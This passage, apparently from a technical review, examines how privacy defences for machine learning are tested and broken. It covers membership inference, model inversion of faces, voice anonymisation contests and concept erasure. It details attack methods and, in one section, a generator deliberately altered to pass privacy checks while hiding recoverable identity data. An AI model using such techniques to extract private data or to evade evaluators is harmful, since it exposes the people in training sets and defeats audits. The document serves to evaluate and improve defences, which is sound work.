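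The argument for a privacy guarantee starts from the best possible attacker against a fixed classifier. Let $p$ be the distribution of the classifier's outputs on training records and $p'$ the distribution on all other records. This attacker answers $h^* = p/(p+p')$. Its gain is lowest when $p = p'$, where it always answers one half. Nasr and colleagues cite a proof from the original GAN paper to show that their alternating steps converge to this point, but the proofs in that paper do not cover players that are neural networks.

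In their tests, the attack's success rate fell from 67.6% to 51.6% on Purchase100, a set of shopping records that the classifier sorts into 100 purchasing styles, and from 63% to 51.0% on Texas100, the hospital records. Random guessing would succeed 50% of the time. The classifier's accuracy fell by about four percentage points on each dataset.

Those attack figures are hard to reconcile with the classifier accuracies in the same paper. Consider an attacker who answers "member" whenever the classifier gets a record right. If half the records he tests are members, his success rate is

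$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(\text{training accuracy} - \text{test accuracy})$$

The table shows the results of this formula for the defended classifiers. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, and AlexNet and DenseNet are two neural network designs.

| Defended classifier | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Reported attack success | Success of answering "member" when the classifier is right |
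|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | 92.2% | 76.5% | 51.6% | 58% |
| Texas100 | 55% | 47.5% | 51.0% | 54% |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 66.3% | 43.6% | 50.7% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 80.3% | 67.6% | 51.0% | 56% |

The attack network did worse than this one-line rule in every row. Even against the undefended AlexNet classifier, it scored only 53.2%, while the rule would have scored 77%.

The scoring may be part of the explanation. Nasr and colleagues measure the average probability that the attack network assigns to the right answer, not how often it is right. A network that output 0.52 for every member and 0.48 for every non-member would score 52%, even though a threshold of 0.5 would classify all of them correctly.

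### Threshold attacks

Song and Mittal attacked the defended classifiers with simple rules that need no trained attack network. Besides the correctness rule, they used a confidence rule, in which the attacker answers "member" if the classifier gives the true label a probability above the cutoff for that class. A third rule also considers how the remaining probability is spread over the wrong labels. To set the cutoffs, the attacker trains a shadow model with the same defence as the target.

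| Classifier | Test accuracy | Nasr and colleagues' attack network | Correctness rule | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100, no defence | 80.9% | 67.6% | 59.5% | 67.1% |
| Purchase100, adversarial regularisation | 76.6% | 51.6% | 58.1% | 59.4% |
| Purchase100, early stopping | 76.4% | not tested | 58.2% | 59.2% |
| Texas100, no defence | 52.3% | 63.0% | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| Texas100, adversarial regularisation | 46.4% | 51.0% | 55.1% | 58.6% |
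| Texas100, early stopping | 47.9% | not tested | 55.7% | 59.4% |

The best rule was right 59.5% of the time against the defended Purchase100 classifier and 58.6% against the defended Texas100 classifier. Nasr and colleagues had reported 51.6% and 51.0%.

The early-stopping rows are for an ordinary classifier saved partway through training, when its accuracy was close to the defended classifier's. The best rules scored 59.2% and 59.5% against it. Adversarial regularisation reduced leakage, but so did training for less time, which needs neither an attack network nor a reference set. On Texas100, the early-stopped classifier leaked about one point more and was 1.5 points more accurate.

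The attack network receives the same probabilities and true label as the threshold rule, so in principle it could compute the rule itself. Song and Mittal suggest that badly chosen settings, such as the number of hidden layers or the learning rate, keep such networks from doing so. The network's design probably also makes the rule harder to learn. The threshold rule uses only the probability that the classifier gave to the true label, and has only one cutoff per class to learn. In Nasr and colleagues' network, one branch processes the 100 probabilities, another processes the label, and the two join only in the last few layers, so the network has to learn from examples which output goes with which label.

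Training the classifier against the attack network weakens that network more than it weakens the threshold attack. On the undefended Purchase100 classifier, the attack network did slightly better than the threshold attack. On the defended one, the attack network fell by 16 points and the threshold attack by less than 8. The classifier had learned to confuse the network it trained against, but it was still noticeably more confident on its own training records than on other records.

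Amir Houmansadr, one of the designers of adversarial regularisation, later reached a similar view. In *Membership Privacy for Machine Learning Models Through Knowledge Transfer*, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) call it "not an effective defense" because it either fails to stop the attacks or reduces accuracy too much. Their adversarially regularised DenseNet classified only 33.6% of new CIFAR-100 images correctly when attack success was held to 53.7%. Nasr and colleagues had reported 67.6% accuracy for that design, with attack success at 51.0%. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr were promoting a replacement, which trains a second classifier on other records labelled by the first and reached 65.3% accuracy at the same 53.7% attack success.

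### MemGuard, a defence tuned to one attacker

MemGuard, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2019, adds noise to the classifier's output and leaves its training unchanged. For each prediction, it searches for the smallest change that makes one particular attack network output exactly one half while keeping the most likely class the same. This is not min-max training, because MemGuard never updates the attack network in response to the noise.

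Jia and colleagues reported attack success of 50.3% on Texas100 and 50.1% on Location30, a set of location check-ins. Song and Mittal reached 74.2% and 69.1% with their simple rules. The Texas100 result follows almost directly from MemGuard's design. The classifier was right on 99.95% of its training records and 51.77% of new ones, and MemGuard is designed never to change the predicted class, so the correctness rule succeeds about 74% of the time with or without the noise. MemGuard did, however, reduce the success of the confidence threshold on Texas100 from 79.0% to 74.1%.

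Jia and colleagues had tried six attack networks, but four took no account of the defence. The fifth rounded the probabilities to one decimal place to remove the noise, and the sixth used a training method meant to resist small changes. In both, the attacker knew that the output contained noise but not how MemGuard generated it. Song and Mittal argue that a test should let the attacker act after the defence is fixed, with full knowledge of it, so that he can train on shadow models with the same defence.

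### The average record and the most exposed one

Two attacks can both be right 55% of the time, even if one is slightly informative about everyone and the other identifies a tenth of the members with certainty and answers "no" for everybody else. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues that accuracy hides this difference. It proposes measuring the share of members an attack finds (its true-positive rate) when the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members (its false-positive rate) is at most, say, 0.1%.

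Their own attack, the likelihood ratio attack or LiRA, works record by record. The attacker trains many shadow models, some with the target record and some without. He notes how confident each is about the record and fits one normal distribution to each group. He then observes the real classifier's confidence $s$ and computes

$$\frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

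A high ratio means that $s$ is much more likely if the record was in the training set. Carlini and colleagues found the attack ten times as powerful as earlier ones at low false-positive rates.

This measure still averages over records. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) used 20,000 undefended classifiers, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 4% of members overall, but it succeeded 99.9% of the time on the most exposed photograph. The photographs at greatest risk had wrong labels or showed something ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land.

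Like mutual information, the attack network's gain in adversarial regularisation is an average, so one person's complete loss of privacy barely changes it. With 20,000 training records, a classifier that revealed only one person's membership would raise the gain by less than 0.00002.

Training thousands of models for every test is impractical, so Aerni and colleagues added 500 *canaries* to the data, records chosen to be as vulnerable as the most vulnerable real ones. They attacked only the canaries, using 64 models. They re-tested defences on CIFAR-10 this way, adapting the attack where the standard one did not suit the defence. The table gives the share of members the attack identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

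| Defence | What it does | Standard attack, typical records | Adapted attack, canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| HAMP | Trains for less confident answers and randomises the released probabilities | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | Keeps the training loss from falling below a floor | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | Trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final one on their answers | 6.8% | 52.7% |
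| Data-free distillation | Trains a copy of the classifier on synthetic images only | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| Self-supervised learning (MoCo) | Learns features without using labels | 2.0% | 65.0% |

Data-free distillation looked like the most private defence in the standard test but was the second worst on canaries. None of the five defences trains against a simulated attacker, and Aerni and colleagues left out adversarial regularisation and MemGuard because earlier work had already broken them. The table is therefore evidence about how researchers test defences and adds nothing new about min-max training. Differentially private training gave the best protection at comparable accuracy, even with too little noise for a useful formal guarantee.

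Two of the attacks show how an attacker adapts to a particular defence. HAMP scrambles the released probabilities but keeps their order, so the attacker can ignore the probabilities and check how often the predicted label is right on 18 slightly altered copies of a photograph. SELENA labels each record using only the models that did not train on it. This can still leak information, because some of those models may have trained on a near-duplicate with a wrong label and will reproduce that label. Aerni and colleagues therefore used mislabelled photographs with near-duplicates as canaries for SELENA.

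*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) reports a similar failure for tokenizers, which split text into word pieces for a language model. A tokenizer's vocabulary can reveal what text it learned from. Deleting the most revealing pieces cut a naive attack's AUC to 0.548, where 0.5 is guessing, but an attacker who measured how texts break into fragments reached 0.694. This experiment did not involve min-max training either.

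### How far to trust the stronger attacks

Stronger attacks can also overstate leakage. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) identifies two sources of error, one of which is overlap between training sets. Evaluators usually train every shadow model on a random half of one fixed pool of records. Because the training sets overlap, the models' outputs vary less than they would with independent data, and members and non-members look easier to tell apart. The variance is multiplied by about $1 - N/N_+$, where $N$ is the size of each training set and $N_+$ the size of the pool. When each model trains on half the pool, a true AUC of 0.60 would appear as about 0.64 if all the variation came from the choice of records. The 20,000 classifiers behind the 4% and 99.9% figures were also trained on halves of one pool, so both figures may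 be somewhat too high, though this can hardly account for the difference between them.

The other error comes from pooling the scores of many records and applying one cutoff. The average false-positive rate may be 0.1% while the rate for some records is much higher. In the experiments of Jälkö and colleagues, pooling overstated the average leakage, and rescaling each record's scores before pooling brought the estimate close to the true average. They do not dispute that some people can be at much greater risk than the average.

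*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that LiRA loses much of its advantage when developers prevent overfitting. The records it flags at very low false-positive rates also change from run to run, although its ranking of records remains informative. Its precision falls further when members are rare. At a true-positive rate of 4% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 98% of flagged records are members if half the tested records are members, but only about 29% are if one in a hundred is.

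*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) concludes that these attacks are a weak threat under realistic conditions, and that relying on them can lead developers to sacrifice accuracy for needlessly strong defences. However, *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) finds that models which generalise well still expose some of their training records, typically outliers and records that are noisy or hard to classify.

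By these standards, an attack that succeeds 59.5% of the time against adversarial regularisation is weak against most individuals. That success rate still contradicts the claim that the strongest attacker could do no better than guess, as does the success rate of the correctness rule, which needs no shadow models.

### Recovering faces from a trained classifier

A *model inversion* attack on a face classifier tries to find out what the people in its training set look like. The attacker has the classifier's weights, a list of the names it can recognise, and a public image generator, but, unlike an attacker who inverts a released representation, has nothing that came from a particular photo. The attacker picks a name and adjusts the generator's input until the classifier is confident that the generated face belongs to that person. The score is again the share of generated faces that a separate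 recogniser identifies correctly.

Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, tested in October whether the claims for recent defences survive small changes to the attack. They kept the generator and the defended classifiers the same. They replaced the attack's loss with cross-entropy, in one version with an added twist called negative label smoothing, and made the learning rate ten times as high. The twist matters against classifiers that are very sure of themselves. Write $p_c$ for the probability that the classifier gives to the chosen name $c$, and $o_c$ for the raw score behind it. The slope of the loss is

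$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_c} = p_c - q_c$$

In ordinary cross-entropy the target $q_c$ is 1, so the slope vanishes as $p_c$ approaches 1 and the search stalls. With negative smoothing, $q_c$ is about 1.05, so the slope never reaches zero.

The table shows the results on FaceScrub, a set of photographs of 530 celebrities, for one network design. The last column gives the best result among the standard attack and the two new versions.

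| Defence | What it does | Standard attack | Best of three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| NegLS | Trains the classifier to be overconfident | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| TL-DMI | Trains only the deeper layers on private photos | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| MID | Penalises information about the photo in the network's features | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| Trap-MID | Plants a decoy pattern for the attack to find | 40.1% | 87.3% |
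| MIDRE | Erases random parts of the training photos | 45.6% | 70.4% |

NegLS seemed to remove 87% of the attack's success in the standard test, but it removed only 29% against the best of the three attacks. All the defences in the table still did better than no defence, and on CelebA the adapted attacks raised the success rate against NegLS only from 34.0% to 35.9%.

As Smith and colleagues describe them, none of these defences trains against a simulated privacy attacker. The study does include "adversarial training", but the simulated opponent there alters the input image to cause a wrong answer, so that min-max game has a different purpose. The designers of NegLS had already tested it against a higher learning rate and a cross-entropy loss, but only separately. A defender can thus run several adaptive tests and still miss a combination that defeats the defence.

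The choice of recogniser also affects the score. Smith and colleagues tested the same rebuilt faces with a second recogniser, which they had trained to withstand small image changes. The share of faces named correctly rose from 43.0% to 90.1% for the classifier with the stronger adversarial training, but fell from 82.3% to 46.3% for the undefended classifier. They do not treat either recogniser's score as ground truth, and a defence that appears private when measured with one recogniser may not be.

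The same researchers had earlier questioned why such defences work. MID and a related defence, BiDO, aim to weaken the dependence between the private photos and the network's internal features. *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) found that BiDO did not lower the measure of dependence it penalises. When the researchers changed its settings so that the measure fell sharply at three of four layers, the attack's success rose from 78.0% to 81.5%. They argue that these defences instead make classifiers rely more on patterns that people cannot see, so an image generator cannot use them to produce recognisable images.

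To test this, they deliberately trained a classifier to rely on such patterns. The attack identified 5.8% of its faces in the October study, and neither adapted version of the attack did better. But relying on these patterns also makes the classifier easy to fool with tiny, invisible changes to a photo. The same researchers built the classifier and chose the attacks, so its resistance to an attack designed specifically against it remains untested.

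## Public contests and surveys of how defences are tested

The designers of a defence usually choose the attacks that test it, so tests by outsiders are useful. The best-organised outside tests are in speech research. The VoicePrivacy Challenges of 2020, 2022, 2024 and 2026 invite teams to disguise voices, and the organisers decide how an attacker trains against every entry. A separate contest in late 2024 had teams compete to break the disguises.

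### How much the attacker knows

An anonymiser takes a recording and outputs the same words in a different, often artificial, voice. The attacker has reference recordings of a known person and must decide whether an anonymised recording comes from that person. The score is the attacker's equal error rate, which Srivastava and colleagues also used in their speech experiment. A rate of 50% means the attacker is guessing, and a lower rate means less privacy.

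The 2020 contest used three attackers, who differ in what they do with the anonymiser:

| Attacker | Reference recordings | Speaker recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Original speech | Learned from original speech |
| Lazy-informed | Anonymised speech | Learned from original speech |
| Semi-informed | Anonymised speech | Learned from anonymised speech |

The semi-informed attacker is the speech version of the fresh-attacker test. He runs about 104,000 recordings of 921 speakers through the frozen anonymiser and trains a new recogniser on the output. He is called semi-informed because he doesn't know which new voice the anonymiser picked for a given recording. The 2022 and 2024 contests used only this attacker, while *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy* (2026) still tests an ignorant attacker as well.

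Retraining the attacker can remove nearly all of a voice disguise's protection. One of the organisers' baselines shifts the resonances of the voice by a random amount in each recording. In tests for the 2026 contest, the retrained attacker's error rate was 4.7% on the disguised speech and 3.9% on the original speech. The disguise affected speech recognition more, raising a recogniser's error rate from 1.8% to 10.0%.

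The attacker's training speech must also be anonymised in the same way as the speech under attack. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) report in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* that one team broke this rule in 2024, and warn that the resulting attacker may be too weak. The attacker had an error rate of 40.4% against one of that team's systems, which had the best balance of privacy and usefulness in the top privacy category.

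### One adversarially trained anonymiser out of 36

Thirteen teams entered 36 anonymisers in 2024. The attacker's error rate was 4.6% on the original speech. It was at least 10% against 28 entries, at least 30% against 15 and at least 40% against six. The highest rate, 49.5%, came from a system that transcribes the speech and has a synthetic voice read out the text. This keeps only the words, so a program that recognises four emotions scored 31% on the system's output, compared with 71% on the original speech and 25% for guessing.

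Only one of the 36 descriptions mentions min-max training against a speaker recogniser. That entry, from Nankai University, uses a gradient reversal layer to remove the speaker's identity from the part of the representation that carries rhythm and intonation. The attacker's average error rate against it was 27% (34% for women and 20% for men), which put it among six entries between 20% and 30%. Other entries may use such training in components that the short descriptions leave out. Several use generative adversarial networks, but there the opponent judges whether speech sounds real, not who is speaking.

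The VoicePrivacy results are good evidence of how much a standard test can overstate privacy. They provide little evidence about min-max training, because the attack contest did not include the Nankai system.

### The contest for attackers

The organisers released the data in September 2024, and teams had until 5 December to submit attacks. The targets were three of the organisers' baselines and four entries from the 2024 contest that had scored at least 40%. Attackers received anonymised speech and a description of each system, plus its code where available.

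*The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports on 55 sets of results from eleven teams. The best attacks lowered the error rates by 7 to 18 percentage points, or 25% to 44% of their original values. One team had the best attack on six of the seven anonymisation systems. The standard attacker had trained from scratch on about 360 hours of speech, whereas the winning team adapted a network that could already recognise speakers to the anonymised speech. A weak anonymiser can therefore show a high error rate in the standard test because the attacker learned poorly. The stronger attacks also changed the ranking of the anonymisers, so the standard test had not ranked them reliably.

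Reports differ on how much privacy remained. The 2025 report gives error rates above 25% for the best anonymisers. The 2026 paper states in one place that all seven systems stayed at or above 20%, and in another that four fell below it. The second statement is probably a mistake, unless it includes later attacks, because those four started at 40% or more and a loss of at most 18 points would leave them at 22% or higher. The systems still gave some protection, but an error rate of 25% is far below the near-guessing level that the first test suggested.

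One entry trained only on transcripts of the speech. It broke the rules by using an undeclared language model, but its approach shows a limit of any voice disguise. The contest requires anonymisers to preserve the words, so they cannot hide a speaker whose words identify them.

### The 2026 attacker

The organisers of the contest that began in March 2026 strengthened the standard attacker. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, by Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, describes an attacker built on a network pretrained on 94,000 hours of speech. The organisers trained it further on about 9,000 hours of speech altered by voice-conversion software, and each team then adapts it to its own anonymised speech.

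The organisers' strongest 2024 baseline had an error rate of 34% in that year's test and 21.3% in the new one. Only part of this drop comes from the better attacker, because the new test also includes pairs of speakers of different genders, which are easier to tell apart if the disguise leaves traces of gender.

A second track covers four languages. One of its baselines transcribes the speech and synthesises it again without copying the original rhythm or pitch. The attacker's error rates were:

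| Language | Original speech | Anonymised speech |
|---|---|---|
| French | 7.5% | 46.5% |
| Spanish | 4.9% | 45.7% |
| German | 11.4% | 47.3% |
| English | 4.8% | 22.7% |

The same anonymiser looks almost perfect in three languages but much weaker in English, and Miao and colleagues do not explain why. The anonymiser may leak more in English, or the attacker may be better at English because the altered speech it trained on started out as English recordings. If the second explanation is right, the rates near 50% partly reflect a weak attacker, and a defender who tested only in German could not tell.

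Another baseline in this track seems to have made speakers easier to recognise. The attacker's error rate was lower on anonymised speech than on original speech in all four languages, and the average fell from 7.1% to 2.4%. The comparison is imperfect because an attacker trained on anonymised speech may do worse on original speech, but this anonymiser clearly gave no protection.

### What a contest leaves out

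Contests limit what attackers can do. The 2026 rules forbid teams to change the standard attacker's design or settings, which makes entries comparable but leaves stronger attackers untested. The attack contest allowed more freedom, but it still had a deadline and a list of approved training data, published in *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024), and real attackers face neither limit. Tomashenko and colleagues cite later work in which attackers recognised speakers from the timing of their speech or did better with other networks.

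A real attacker may also know something about the speaker. *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy* gives its attackers the speaker's household size and neighbourhood, the latter at several levels of detail. It tests whether they can single out exactly one person, which is closer to the legal idea of anonymity than an average error rate is.

The equal error rate also averages over speakers, so it can stay the same while a few people become easy to identify. An alternative, *similarity rank disclosure*, measures how much an attacker learns about a speaker's identity from the true speaker's rank in a list ordered by similarity, both on average and in the worst case. *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (2026) applies it to systems from the 2024 contest and finds leaks that the error rate had missed.

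### How often researchers run strong tests

*Privacy-Preserving Action Recognition* (Ul Amin, Ayaz and colleagues, 2026) reviews 32 papers on recognising what people do in a video without revealing who they are or what they look like. Adversarial training is the most common method. By the review's count, 20 papers used naive attackers and three used adaptive ones. Fewer than 15% tested a defence on a second dataset, and about 40% released their code. According to the review, many papers leave out attackers that retrain with knowledge of the defence, which inflates the reported privacy, and most measure privacy against a single attacker design.

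The counts from Ul Amin and colleagues are rough. They say that under 10% of papers test adaptive attackers, but they name four exceptions, which would be 12.5% of 32 papers, and one of their tables shows an adaptive attacker in a fifth. Their shares for the five families of methods (52%, 20%, 12%, 8% and 8%) fit a total of 25 papers exactly, but not 32. Their table of 28 papers lists several attackers for seven and gives no number for 20, so the claim about a single attacker design rests partly on what papers did not report.

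A bigger problem is that the review uses "naive" inconsistently. In some passages it means an attacker who knows nothing about the defence, and in another it means a classifier trained on the defended videos, which is close to a fresh attacker. Some of the 20 papers may therefore have tested a fresh attacker, so the review is better evidence that researchers rarely adapt their attacks to the defence than that they rarely retrain the attacker.

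The review counts tests and runs no new attacks, so it does not measure leaks either. A defence that nobody has attacked properly may still be private. The VoicePrivacy results suggest how large the error from weak testing can be, but those attackers had at least retrained on the anonymised speech, while the simulated attackers in some older tests had not.

Ul Amin and colleagues propose a common protocol in which every paper would report how well a fixed reference attacker, such as a two-layer network that reads the representation, recovers private attributes. Later stages would add several kinds of attacker, including adaptive ones. The fixed attacker would make papers easier to compare, but designers could train their encoders against it, so it has the same weakness as the simulated attacker.

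They also mistakenly write that a weak attacker gives a lower bound on privacy. Strong and weak attackers both give upper bounds, and the weak attacker's is looser.

### Generators that hide the identity on purpose

Even a well-trained fresh attacker can miss a leak designed to evade it. Kang Liu, Benjamin Tan and Siddharth Garg showed this in *Subverting Privacy-Preserving GANs* (2021). They studied image generators that take a photo of a face and produce a new picture with the same expression but without the person's identity. Developers check such generators by measuring how well a trained network can identify people from the new pictures. Liu, Tan and Garg altered the generators so that the pictures passed these checks but carried hidden data about the original photo. Someone who knew how to extract the data could identify the person and even rebuild the photo.

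A variation on the XOR code shows how far this could go. Suppose that every picture contains some faint, random-looking pixel noise, $R$. The generator feeds $R$ into a cipher with a secret key, which gives a second string of bits, $F(R)$. It then hides the person's number $S$ elsewhere in the picture as the XOR of $S$ and $F(R)$. Whoever holds the key reads $R$, computes $F(R)$ and recovers $S$ every time. Without the key, both strings look like noise. A fresh attacker could train on a million labelled pictures and still do no better than chance, because finding the pattern would mean breaking the cipher. (This is a simplified illustration, not the method that Liu, Tan and Garg used.)

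A trained classifier's failure therefore shows only that it found no pattern it could learn. This matters most to a company that buys an encoder, because training more attackers would not rule out a hidden channel. The company would need to trust the supplier or train the encoder itself.

The result is weaker evidence about honest developers, because ordinary min-max training uses no secret key and is not designed to produce a cipher. However, it rewards any code that the simulated attacker cannot read, and the plain XOR code shows that such a code can still contain the whole secret. A larger fresh attacker would probably find an accidental code of that kind, although a larger network would not help against a good cipher.

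### Deployed systems

Neither the VoicePrivacy reports nor the action-recognition review documents a leak from a deployed system that used min-max training. The contests use audiobook recordings, and according to the review, researchers in its field have barely tested their methods on the devices people would use. Elazar and Goldberg's attack on tweet encoders and Wang and colleagues' attack on face encoders also used research datasets.

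The lack of documented leaks is weak evidence of safety, partly because few such systems may be in use. A leak would also be hard for users or the company to notice, because an attacker who has stored a service's representations can train a model on them on his own computer, without contacting the service again.

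## Guarantees that do not depend on the game

Training an encoder against a neural attacker shows how well that attacker does, but however long the training runs, it doesn't bound how well other attackers would do. To get a bound, the defender has to set up the problem so that they can calculate how well the best attacker can do. They can consider only attackers simple enough that a formula finds the best one, limit what the encoder can send, or add random noise of a known size.

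### Attackers with a formula

Suppose the attacker estimates the secret $s$ as a weighted sum of the released numbers plus a constant, and its loss is the average squared error. Linear regression then gives the best weights directly. With a single released number $z$, the lowest loss is

$$\min_{w,b}\; \mathbb{E}\big[(s - wz - b)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(s)\,(1-\rho^2)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $s$ and $z$. The attacker explains a share $\rho^2$ of the variation in the secret, and no further training can improve on that.

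Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti (2019), in *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning*, solved the whole game for this kind of attacker. Their encoder and task predictor are linear too. The encoder's objective is neither convex nor differentiable, but they still found a formula for its global optimum. First, rescale the inputs so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Write $c_y$ for the covariances of the rescaled inputs with the task label, $c_s$ for their covariances with the secret, and $\lambda$ for the weight on privacy, between 0 and 1. Then compute the matrix

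$$B = \lambda\, c_s c_s^{\top} - (1-\lambda)\, c_y c_y^{\top}$$

Each eigenvector of $B$ is a direction in the data, and its eigenvalue is the weighted leakage from releasing that direction minus the weighted benefit to the task. The best encoder releases the directions with negative eigenvalues and drops the others.

For example, suppose two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are uncorrelated and every variance is 1. The task label has a covariance of 0.6 with each input. The secret has a covariance of 0.8 with $x_1$ and none with $x_2$. From both inputs, a linear predictor explains 72% of the variation in the label, and a linear attacker explains 64% of the variation in the secret. At $\lambda = \tfrac12$, only one eigenvalue is negative, so the encoder releases the single number $0.41x_1 + 0.91x_2$. From that number, the predictor explains 63% and the attacker 11%.

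A kernel version first replaces the inputs with a large, fixed set of nonlinear functions of them. Without approximation, its computing time grows with the cube of the number of records, so ten times the data takes about a thousand times as long.

Sadeghi and colleagues tested their encoders on photographs of 38 people lit from five directions. The encoder had to preserve each person's identity and hide the lighting direction. The attacker identified the direction 20% of the time, which is chance level, compared with 96% from the raw photographs and 40% from an encoder trained with Roy and Boddeti's entropy objective. The task predictor identified 86% of the people, slightly less than the 89% with the entropy objective. On census records, an attacker with a hidden layer predicted gender no more accurately than always guessing the more common one.

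The guarantee is narrower than these tests suggest. It applies only to attackers that are linear in the released numbers, and its bounds do not hold exactly for new people because they rest on covariances calculated from the training records.

### A deep encoder and an exact attacker

Sadeghi, Wang and Boddeti (2021), in *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers*, kept the exact attacker but made the encoder a deep network. Their attacker is a kernel ridge regression, a linear regression on a large, fixed set of nonlinear functions of the representation, with a penalty on large weights. At each step, the training program encodes a batch of records and solves for the best attacker on that batch. It then changes the encoder's weights to improve the objective, accounting for how the attacker's solution will shift. Because the attacker is solved afresh at each step, the two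 cannot cycle as they do in the $\theta w$ game, and training becomes an ordinary minimisation.

This attacker is much stronger than a linear one, and with the Gaussian kernel used in the paper it can read the XOR code. Solving for it takes time proportional to the cube of the batch size, which is practical for batches of a few hundred records. However, the encoder now reaches only a local optimum instead of the global one. The attacker is also optimal only for one batch and one kernel.

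They therefore trained new neural networks to predict the secret from each frozen encoder's output. The data were 1,000 German credit records, and the secret was the applicant's age group. Always guessing the more common group is right 81% of the time. The new attacker was right 80.1% of the time against their encoder. Against an encoder trained by ordinary gradient descent-ascent, it averaged 87.1%, about the same as on the raw records (87.0%), and its accuracy varied by several percentage points between training runs.

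### Erasing a concept from linear classifiers

Many defenders already have representations from a large pretrained model and don't want to train an encoder. They can use *concept erasure*, which edits those representations to remove an attribute, called the concept. *LEACE* (2023) replaces the game against a linear attacker with a formula.

The formula depends on an exact condition. No linear classifier can do better than ignoring the representation if and only if every class has the same average representation. The "if" direction follows from Jensen's inequality. For any linear classifier and convex loss, the average loss on a class is at least the loss on that class's average representation. If every class has the same average, the classifier therefore does no better than one that gives everybody the same answer.

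So the eraser only has to make the class averages equal, and LEACE does this with the smallest possible change. It rescales the representations so that all directions have equal variance, removes the directions in which the class averages differ, and undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no attribute, it removes at most one direction. Eid and colleagues' defence for photographs removes similar directions repeatedly while the encoder trains.

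After LEACE was applied to short biographies encoded by BERT, a language model, logistic regression could no longer recover gender, and its accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. LEACE ran about a hundred times faster than an earlier method that trained against a linear attacker.

LEACE would leave the XOR code exactly as it is, because both values of the secret have the same average code, (0.5, 0.5).

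Even against linear attackers, erasure leaves a gap when the sensitive attribute is related to the task. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) studies hospitals that share representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung. The sensitive attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past invasive treatment and often goes with the diagnosis. The hospital would like linear classifiers to learn nothing about the tube among all patients, and also nothing among patients with the same diagnosis, because an attacker might know the diagnosis.

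He and colleagues prove that a hospital cannot have both and still keep a linear signal for the diagnosis. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average representations of patients with and without a collapsed lung, and let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ be the shares of patients with and without a tube who have a collapsed lung. If the tube makes no difference to the average within either diagnosis, the averages for patients with and without a tube differ by

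$$(\pi_1 - \pi_0)(m_1 - m_0)$$

The first factor is not zero, because the tube and the diagnosis are related. The averages can therefore match only if $m_1 = m_0$, and then no linear classifier can detect a collapsed lung.

LEACE makes the overall averages match, so it either destroys the diagnostic signal or leaves traces of the tube within each diagnosis. In the experiments, an attack on the LEACE-treated representations did worse than guessing the tube from the diagnosis alone, which an auditor could easily mistake for success. Yet the attacker could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The same thing happened with all four image encoders that He and colleagues tested on pairs of facial attributes.

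Their own version instead erases the differences within each diagnosis. It recovers most of the diagnostic accuracy that LEACE loses, with similar leakage within each diagnosis, but an attacker can still infer the tube from the diagnosis. It is also guaranteed only against linear attackers, and only on the records the hospital used to fit it.

### Erasure against nonlinear attackers

*LEACE: Perfect Linear Concept Erasure in Closed Form* (2023) conjectures that no feasible method can hide a concept from every nonlinear attacker while doing little damage to the representation, unless the defender knows in detail how the data were generated. It notes that, in the worst case, the representation could hold the information in encrypted form, and the eraser would have to break the cipher to remove it. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes the general problem of nonlinear erasure as still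 largely open.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) tests earlier erasers by attacking each erased representation with several kinds of nonlinear classifier and reporting the highest accuracy. On three text datasets, each with two versions of the BERT representations, even the best earlier eraser let the classifiers predict the attribute with accuracy 8 to 14 points above chance.

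The Obliviator method replaces the simulated attacker with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which measures how strongly functions of the representation correlate with functions of the attribute, summed over a very large family of functions. For suitable families, the true value is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent, in which case no attacker can learn anything about the attribute from the representation. Obliviator trains a series of small encoders that reduce the statistic step by step, and the attacker's accuracy fell close to chance.

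Accuracy on the task fell a good deal. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, compared Obliviator with their own newer method. Their encoder also reduces the same statistic, while a second network learns to rebuild the original representation from the erased one plus the attribute. The rebuilding encourages the encoder to keep everything except the attribute. The table compares how well the two methods predict professions from biographies while hiding gender, at about the same gender accuracy.

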